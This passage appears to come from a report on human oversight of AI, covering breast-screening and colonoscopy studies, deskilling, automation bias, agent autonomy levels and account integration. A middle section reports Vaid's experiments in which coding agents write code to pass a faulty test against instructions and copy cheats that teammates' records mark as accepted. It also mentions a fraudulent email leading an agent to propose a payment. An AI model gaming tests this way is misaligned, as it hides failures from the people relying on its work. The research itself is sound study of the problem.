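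The detection result is strong, and the interval-cancer result is good. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new process if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but it does not establish that it prevents interval cancers. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

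The benefit may also depend on people getting used to the system. In the first 80,000 women, AI-supported reading found 20% more cancers than double reading, and in the full trial it found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the software and perhaps trusted it more. Chance could also explain the difference, but the software's level cannot, because it did not change.

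The software failed to process 342 examinations, which went back to ordinary double reading. That was easy during the trial because the same radiologists were already double-reading half the women. If the software failed in a programme that had cut its staff, the remaining radiologists would have about 80% more readings to do, the same problem a programme would face when falling back from Vara's sole reading. A programme that had moved its spare radiologists to other work in the same hospital could call them back. The 44% saving is therefore also a rough measure of dependence on the software, and how dangerous that dependence is depends on what managers do with the time saved.

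### What an agent can reach

A software agent's integration can grow in seconds. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates autonomy from agency, by which Feng and colleagues mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools largely determine its agency. In the paper's example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs constantly in the background, unsupervised, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for guidance has more agency and less autonomy.

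Suppose someone has a personal agent that must get her approval before any consequential action. This makes her an approver, which is level 4 of the five levels defined by Feng and colleagues. She connects the agent to her email, then her calendar, her bank and her employer's shared files. Her role is the same after each step, but the agent can now read and change far more, and more of her life depends on it, especially once she stops checking the calendar herself.

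The accounts also affect one another. Many services send password-reset links by email, so an agent with access to her inbox may be able to get into accounts she never connected. The agent can also carry information between any two connected accounts. Two accounts form one pair, five form ten, and ten form 45. Her approval may cover only the last step in a chain of actions across accounts. If a fraudulent email leads the agent to propose a payment, she sees an ordinary request to pay an invoice.

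The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose are a partial answer. A third party would approve an agent's maximum level of autonomy for a stated set of tools and a stated environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed. This would work for a developer who adds a tool for editing databases. It fits personal agents less well, because users connect tools and accounts themselves, possibly several in an afternoon. A certificate might instead list the kinds of account an agent may combine, which would limit integration rather than autonomy.

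### Why a group may not have a level

Each connection also adds complexity, which here means both the number of interacting parts in a system and the difficulty of predicting or checking its behaviour. The two usually go together, but a payroll program can have thousands of parts and still be predictable. Groups of AI agents tend to be complex in both respects, because each agent is hard to predict and its output becomes another agent's input.

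A group of agents does not simply have the same level as its members. Feng and colleagues point out that if every agent in a group were at level 1, they would all be waiting for someone to give them work. If all were at level 5, they might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit the group.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how much an agent's conduct depends on the agents around it. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents each received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

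When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, in which code that passed the visible tests was marked "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The agents in that comparison saw whatever their own teammates had produced, so a later experiment with planted records gives a cleaner estimate. Adding one accepted cheat to those records raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably so high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a separate experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Cheating also rose in two other OpenAI models, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra.

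Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

None of this involved a change in the agents' level of autonomy. The agents in the planted-record experiment had the same model, the same tools and no user to consult, whether or not the record contained a cheat. A regulator who tested one of them alone, or among honest teammates, could have measured its autonomy correctly and still badly misjudged how it would behave at work.

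Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Nothing was labelled "accepted". Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where the planted honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% where they posted warnings. When the networks moved to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

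An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the reviewed code in the record still went on to cheat. The timing of warnings mattered more. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before it is accepted.

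These rates come from programming problems built around a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates do not predict how often agents cheat in ordinary use. They do cast doubt on the obvious remedy of lowering each agent's level by making a person approve its work. A busy approver who relied on the visible tests would mark the cheats as accepted, and the other agents would then copy them.

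## Deskilling and how to tell it from other changes

A doctor who checks an AI's work has to be able to do some of that work herself. When people who use AI seem to get worse at doing the work themselves, researchers and journalists tend to call it deskilling. The word covers at least four different changes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

### Four changes with one name

Breast screening offers an example of each:

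- A radiologist loses a skill if she could once find faint cancers on her own and, after years of reading with AI, no longer can. This is deskilling in the strict sense.
- A trainee who has always read with AI may never acquire the skill. She has nothing to lose, so comparing her own work before and after will not reveal the problem.
- A radiologist who has got used to the AI's marks may miss the cue when they are gone. She half waits for them and searches less carefully, but she still knows how to search and would probably do it properly again if the AI stayed off.
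- Radiologists may drop a skill they no longer need, much as drivers with satellite navigation get worse at finding their own way and mostly don't mind.

Medical writers often use a slightly different list. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with three terms: deskilling, "never-skilling" (which Natali and colleagues call upskilling inhibition) and "mis-skilling", which means learning something false from an AI's mistakes. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" for dropping a skill, in a letter to a medical journal about the colonoscopy study described below. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and put the effort elsewhere. They consider this harmless unless the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is missing or wrong.

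The simplest test is to switch the AI off and measure how well people work without it. Any of the four changes can produce a poor score, so telling them apart takes more measurements.

| Change | Score when the AI goes off | Score some weeks later, still without AI | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | Below the person's own earlier score | Still low without retraining | The same person's score before AI |
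| Never acquiring it | Low, with no earlier score to compare | Rises at the pace of ordinary learning | Trainees who learned without AI |
| Missing a cue | Below the earlier score | Close to the earlier score | Where people look and how long they search |
| Dropping an unneeded skill | Below the earlier score | Still low | How often anyone needs the skill, and what happens then |

A test of skill alone cannot show whether a loss of skill is harmful, because that depends on what the job requires. Radiologists who become slower at reading normal mammograms because AI now reports them need the lost speed only when the software fails.

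Failure to learn a skill is probably the easiest change to overlook. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the data companies collect on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether people are learning, but only on a small scale. A hospital could therefore see steady results for years because its senior doctors were skilled, even as its junior doctors learned less than their predecessors had.

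### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI for colonoscopy draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth.

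*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study first compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists performed all of them. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

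Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The rate fell at all four centres.

But something besides AI also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' sex, whether they were over 60, and alarm symptoms such as bleeding. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come in, so the adjustment may have missed important differences between the two groups. The study also had no comparison centres without AI, which would have shown whether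 detection was falling anyway over the same months.

The AI-assisted procedures add to this doubt. If the doctors had only become dependent on the tool, they should have done at least as well as before when they had it. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be chance. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in those trials had used AI before.

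Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean. A centre that does unusually well for three months has often been a bit lucky, so its next three months will tend to look worse even if nobody's skill has changed. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the biggest fall, about 12 points. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. In UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes this pattern as a sign that the best performers are most at risk. That is possible, but luck would produce the same pattern.

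Another of the critics' arguments seems weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in adenomas per colonoscopy or in the detection of advanced adenomas. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is similar to the fall in the detection rate. The result missed significance (p = 0.071) because the measure is noisier. Detection of advanced adenomas held steady, but these tend to be large and easy to see, so a doctor searching less carefully might still find them.

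The study may not have measured skill at all. These doctors had used AI for about three months after decades without it, and they were still using it on other days. Budzyń and colleagues say that the skill of such experienced people is unlikely to change much in so short a time. They say this to rule out other causes of the decline, but it also counts against deskilling. They explain the decline by suggesting that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it, which is more like lacking a prompt than losing an ability. An eye-tracking experiment they cite supports this, since endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe such doctors as looking for the AI's markings instead of polyps.

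The fall in detection is worth taking seriously, but the study cannot establish that AI caused it. Even if AI did, "deskilling" is probably the wrong word. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating in their reply to the letters.

### Thirteen endoscopists in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a trial that could distinguish a temporary effect from a lasting one. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, and seven were trainees with between 100 and 1,000.

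The last row of the table compares unaided detection afterwards with unaided detection before. An odds ratio below 1 means detection became less likely.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When the "after" period took place | While AI was still in use on other days | After AI was removed | After AI was removed |
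| Without AI, before | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly once the AI was gone. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse.

However, finding no significant change does not rule out a decline. The interval for the experienced doctors extends down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Polish and Norwegian intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a moderate decline would be consistent with both studies.

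The trainees' detection rate seems to have risen by more than four points between the first phase and the third, yet the odds ratio is almost exactly 1, because the share of colonoscopies each trainee performed changed. Three of the seven performed only 17, 25 and 14 colonoscopies in the third phase, so the result depends mostly on the other four. Those three had also started with below-average rates, so the group's third-phase rate would still have been about 36% if every trainee had kept their initial rate.

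The trainees' result also lacks a clear comparison. About 17 months passed between their first and third phases, and trainees would normally improve over that time, so an unchanged result could mean either that AI did no harm or that it slowed their learning. Their third-phase patients were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps more likely, and the third-phase odds ratio does not adjust for them. Only a group of trainees who never used AI could show whether the others had failed to acquire a skill.

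The two studies also counted different things. The Norwegian one left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which AI helps a lot with finding. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less detected from 26.5% to 33.7%. A doctor who had come to depend on AI might therefore miss mostly tiny polyps, which would lower the Polish measure but not the Norwegian one.

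Together, the studies fit a temporary lapse in attention better than a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues similarly suggest that the effect may be stronger while doctors switch between working with and without AI, and may fade once the AI is gone. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Perhaps they paid it little attention, which would make its removal a weak test of its effects.

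A third study also found no decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched procedures. Detection without AI did not decline for anyone, and it improved among those who were already good at it. The study team included developers of the AI system, and doctors may improve over three years for many reasons unrelated to the AI. Still, this study had the longest follow-up of the three, so lasting deskilling should have been easiest to see there.

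Deskilling could be easier to distinguish from other changes in radiology than in colonoscopy, because radiologists can read the same mammogram again. A screening programme could test its radiologists on one set of old images with known outcomes before it introduces AI, on the day it switches the AI off, and a month later. Using the same images each time would rule out differences between patients as an explanation for any change. Including a group who never used AI would separate the effects of AI from those of time and practice.

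### Learning something new with AI

The best evidence on the failure to acquire a skill is a randomised trial from the AI company Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

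Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the AI. All 26 people in the AI group finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 in the other group.

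More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience of programming. They had never known Trio, so they had not lost any skill in it. Experienced people can therefore also fail to acquire a skill when their work brings them something new. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, and Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This is a problem for human oversight, since people who supervise AI-written code have to find its errors.

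How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their code, and they were the slowest group and had the lowest average, 24%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the ones who asked questions may simply have been more curious.

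The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the results don't show how much either group would remember in a month, or whether the AI users would catch up once they needed Trio regularly. Current coding agents do far more of the work than a chat assistant built on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, because users don't have to think about what to ask.

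### Ten years with the same system

An hour is far too short a time in which to lose a skill, and even three months is short. In work published in 2018 and described by Scientific American, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

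This is closer to deskilling in the strict sense than anything in the colonoscopy studies, and it is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about unused skills. It also shows how a harmless change can become harmful. While the system ran, it didn't matter that the accountants forgot those tasks, because nobody needed them to remember. It became a problem when the system was withdrawn and they needed those skills again.

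The accountants' system was not AI, and it did the tasks for them. When an AI only puts boxes on a screen, the doctor still has to search the image, so she still practises the skill at least somewhat. The accountants' case is therefore a better guide to what may happen when AI reads normal mammograms alone than when it offers a second opinion. However, one group of accountants is not much to generalise from, and the case does not show how quickly they forgot their skills, which matters for deciding how often people should practise.

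### One tool, three ways of working

Some of the variation in skill comes from the user and not the system. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, gave 244 consultants the same business problem and the same AI model, GPT-4, with no instructions on how to work with it. The consultants had to recommend a brand and write a memo to the chief executive. From nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI, the researchers identified three ways of working:

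| | Share of consultants | How they worked | Reported effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Used AI at every step, questioning and reworking its output | Kept their business skills and learned to work with AI |
| Centaurs | 14% | Decided what to do and how, and used AI for selected parts | Improved their business skills but learned little about AI |
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed over the whole problem and accepted the result with few changes or none | Gained neither |

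*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked the AI for the formula for a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. Centaurs were the most likely to recommend the right brand. Cyborgs sometimes asked the AI to check its own answer, and its reply persuaded them to accept a wrong one. Among self-automators, 44% submitted the AI's output unchanged.

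The column on skill is the weakest part of the research. Candelon and colleagues report no test of what each group could do afterwards without AI, and a single task gives people very little time to gain or lose expertise. The consultants also chose how to work, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because they knew more to begin with. The experiment does show that people given the same tool and the same task divide the work very differently, though a rule based on the system's level of autonomy would treat all 244 consultants alike.

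An employer would also find it hard to tell cyborgs from self-automators. A cyborg who argues with the AI for an hour and then accepts its final version looks the same in the records as a self-automator who accepts the first one. Hospitals that compare an AI scribe's drafts with the signed notes have the same problem.

### What doctors and nurses fear

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of the American doctors and 70% of the nurses surveyed said they were concerned about deskilling from AI. Ipsos polled 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical reference software.

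These figures are opinions and do not show that anyone has lost a skill. The share of doctors who had never used generative AI at work fell from 43% in the company's 2025 survey to 9% in 2026, so many of those who were worried had probably used it for a year or less and were predicting deskilling. It is also unclear which change they had in mind. The survey defined deskilling as an overreliance on AI that reduces skills and the ability to spot its errors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026). This definition combines what people do with an AI's output and what they can do without it.

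Fear of deskilling could itself still matter, because a doctor who worries about losing her skills may practise more or avoid a tool that would help her patients.

### Remedies, and how little anyone has tested them

The most common proposal against deskilling is regular practice with the AI switched off. Siddique recommends it for experienced endoscopists, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest practising on real cases or in simulation, and having hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. Bainbridge made a similar suggestion about factory operators in 1983. None of these writers offers a trial showing that such practice prevents deskilling from AI use, and Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

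The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that scheduled practice without AI would prevent deskilling. Because the software was off on many days, the endoscopists did nearly half of the procedures in the second period (648 of 1,382) without it. That is probably far more unaided practice than a hospital would schedule as a remedy, yet detection fell in those procedures. If AI did cause the fall, unaided practice alone was not enough to prevent it. Practice might work better in longer blocks, or with feedback on what the doctor missed, but nobody seems to have compared these.

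Switching off a useful AI can also harm patients. AI-supported reading found more breast cancers in the MASAI trial, so radiologists who practise on live mammograms without AI could miss some. Practising on old images with known outcomes avoids this risk and gives radiologists immediate feedback, though they may try harder on a test than in routine work.

Another approach is to have the person do the task before seeing the AI's answer. The alerts in the German PRAIM study worked this way, so doctors always did the whole task themselves and still benefited from the software. This ought to protect both their skill and their habit of searching, but PRAIM measured how many cancers were found, not whether the doctors' unaided reading changed. This approach also saves less time than letting the AI go first, a serious drawback for a programme that bought the AI because it was short of radiologists.

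Designers can also prompt users to think. According to MIT Sloan, Kellogg suggests showing how uncertain an answer is, or asking people a few questions before they start a conversation with the AI. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people learning something new may benefit from asking the AI for explanations as well as answers. But the best result came from two participants, so researchers would need to test this by assigning people to do it at random before a training programme relied on it.

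Tests without AI are a more promising way to catch a failure to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without supervision. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those who had reached the teams for major contests, where AI is banned. One reading is that the contests select people who use AI to learn more and screen out those who use it to avoid learning. The data are only correlational, and selecting skilled people doesn't make anyone more skilled, but an employer or a medical board may be content to know who has learned.

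Such tests need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and clearer warnings reduced this only to about 25%. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

It is sometimes sensible to let a skill go. If AI reads the normal mammograms alone, keeping every radiologist quick at reading them means paying for work that is unnecessary on most days. A programme could instead postpone routine screening for a week or two when the software fails, since women without symptoms can usually wait that long. A colonoscopy is harder to interrupt, so an endoscopist whose AI fails halfway through must be able to finish without it.

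## Trust, reliance and apparent autonomy

A doctor who has kept her skill still has to decide whether to use it on each image. When the software labels a mammogram normal, she can study the image, glance at it, or accept the label without looking. Her choice depends on her workload and on what she thinks the software has already done, as well as on how much she trusts it.

### Trust and reliance

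Much of the research on this question builds on *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See. The review treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance, which is whether a person accepts, checks or rejects a system's output. Other things guide reliance too. A radiologist who trusts the software completely may still examine every image because her hospital requires it.

Researchers often blur trust and reliance. Steerling, Siira and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing AI in healthcare*, found only eight studies that looked closely at trust in AI as healthcare providers introduced it. Six defined trust, and one of those definitions treats use of the system as a measure of trust. By this definition, a hospital would take heavy use as a sign of trust even if its staff had no time to do anything else. Two other studies described trust as a relationship between people, such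 as a patient and the clinician who uses the tool. That fits breast screening fairly well, since a woman who attends usually trusts or distrusts the programme and never sees the software.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also ask how precisely trust follows differences in capability between functions and over time. Suppose an image reader reads 98% of 1,000 mammograms correctly, but 15 of its 20 errors fall among the 100 images with the densest tissue. Its accuracy is then 85% on those images and 99.4% on the rest. A doctor who expects 98% accuracy on every image trusts the system too much on the densest images and slightly too little on the others, so she needs to match her trust to its reliability on the case in front of her.

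Too little trust can also worsen results. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may also have written poor prompts. The trial did not test either explanation.

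People can calibrate their trust in a system only if they find out when it was wrong. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge how a model performs across a population. Screening gives doctors even less feedback, because a missed cancer may not surface for a year or more, and by then another doctor may be treating the patient.

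A persuasive explanation can raise trust in wrong answers as easily as in right ones, so software that explains its answers may not prevent misplaced trust. Most such explanations are approximations that a second program computes after the prediction, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output.

### When checking is worth its cost

Even a doctor with perfectly calibrated trust should not check everything. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *L* the loss from an error, *d* the chance that she catches an error if she checks, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, errors cost (1 − *a*)*L* per case on average. A check removes a share *d* of that loss, so it pays when

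*d*(1 − *a*)*L* > *c*

Suppose a hospital's AI system is right 98% of the time, an error costs 1,000, and having a doctor check an output costs 15. Unchecked errors then cost an average of 20 per case. If the doctor catches every error, a check saves 20 on average, so it is worth doing. If she catches only half of them, it saves only 10, and the hospital would do better to accept the output unread. She has to catch more than three-quarters of the errors for checking to save more than it costs.

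| System's accuracy | Saved per check if she catches every error | If she catches three in four | If she catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 98% | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |

A loss of skill can therefore make checking no longer worthwhile, even though the system is no better and its errors are just as harmful. An improvement in the system can do the same. If the system is 99% accurate and a check still costs 15, checking isn't worthwhile even for a doctor who catches every error. Either change can also reduce the doctor's skill further, because a doctor who checks less often gets less practice and may then miss more errors when she does check.

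The rule treats each case separately, so it leaves out the value of checking as practice for when the software fails.

It also leaves out the doctor's mistakes. If the doctor wrongly overturns 1% of correct outputs, and each mistake also costs 1,000, this adds 9.8 per case. Even a doctor who caught every error would then save only about 10 per case. In breast screening this correction would usually be smaller, because an unnecessary recall does much less harm than a missed cancer.

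Another difficulty is that *c* and *L* usually fall on different people. The doctor spends the time, and the patient bears most of the harm. A doctor paid per report has a reason to check too little, and one who fears a lawsuit has a reason to check too much.

Calibrated trust makes checking much cheaper. In the earlier example of 1,000 mammograms, if a doctor catches half of the software's errors, checking every image costs 15,000 and prevents losses of 10,000. Checking only the 100 images with the densest tissue costs 1,500 and prevents losses of 7,500. Images the software misreads may well be hard for her too, but checking this group would pay even if she caught only slightly more than one error in ten. Somebody has to know which images the software is unreliable on, though, and a single accuracy figure for the whole product doesn't provide that.

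### Automation bias

So far we have treated *d* as a fixed property of the person who checks, but in experiments it tends to fall once she has seen the system's answer. This is a form of automation bias, which includes both missing what a system doesn't flag and following its output against other evidence. The problem is older than current AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

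In an eye-tracking study, ten readers from the British breast-screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity on the cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is very nearly a measurement of *d*. At the costs used above, and with software that is right 98% of the time, the value of a check would fall from about 14 to about 8 just because the doctor had seen the AI's output first. The sample was tiny and the researchers deliberately included many errors in the test, so the size of the drop in ordinary screening is uncertain.

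The drop was larger when the advice was wrong rather than missing. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings of how suspicious each mammogram was and told them the ratings came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Sánchez notes that the suggestions had a far higher error rate than products in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers.

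Very skilled people may also have the most to lose from a mediocre aid. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer difficult cancers with computer-aided detection than without it. Six readers are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result makes sense if the software was worse than they were at detecting those cancers.

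*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a much larger nursing experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods. They gave 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses ten historical intensive care cases and asked them to rate how worried they were about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants saw the cases with no AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

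Participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A decline of 100% means that they could no longer tell the two apart, and a decline of 120% means that they worried more about the patients who were not in danger than about those who were. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

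If every prediction had been at one of these extremes, the AI would still have improved average performance as long as fewer than about 36% were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore approve the tool while its nurses missed emergencies they would have caught alone. Many of those were easy cases. The algorithm did badly on some patients whom nurses judged easily without AI, and the nurses followed it instead of correcting it. AI Frontiers reports that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and the researchers do not attribute this to laziness or to deliberately letting the AI choose. However, nearly all the participants were students, and none had a patient to look at.

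Training people in how AI fails does not always protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model or ignore it. For some of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the six cases. According to Sánchez, these physicians reasoned less accurately than those who saw the unaltered advice. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

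Some deference that looks like bias may be reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. This fits the checking rule, since a harder check takes more effort and catches fewer errors. The nurses' behaviour is harder to defend, because they were wrong about cases they could have judged at a glance.

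### When a system seems more autonomous than it is

Apparent autonomy is how autonomous a system seems to its users. It differs from trust, because someone can be right about what a system does and wrong about how well it does it. A driver who knows she has to watch the road, but thinks her car almost never makes a mistake, trusts it too much. A driver who thinks the car is monitoring the road has misjudged its autonomy and is treating a level 2 car as if it were at level 3. Better steering would not correct this mistake and might make it harder to discover.

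Names can encourage this mistake. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", names the company used for level 2 features. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days unless the company changed its marketing. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the second name, and it stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licence. The ruling did not decide whether the names had caused any crashes.

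A survey suggests that a driving system's name can affect how much drivers trust it. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five level 2 systems without mentioning the manufacturers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For the other names, the share was never much above a third. Some drivers surely recognised Tesla's product, so its reputation may explain part of the gap.

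In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested 100 participants in a driving simulator. Some sat in a car that controlled its own steering and speed. Others had a self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. People trusted Iris more, even though both cars drove in exactly the same way.

Making a system seem less human can raise trust as well. *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023) reviews research on the machine heuristic, in which simple interface cues that remind people they are dealing with a machine can lead them to think of it as accurate, objective and neutral. Depicting a system as able to reason or have motives can also create high expectations. A designer could therefore raise trust by making a product look more like a person or more like a machine, without making it more accurate.

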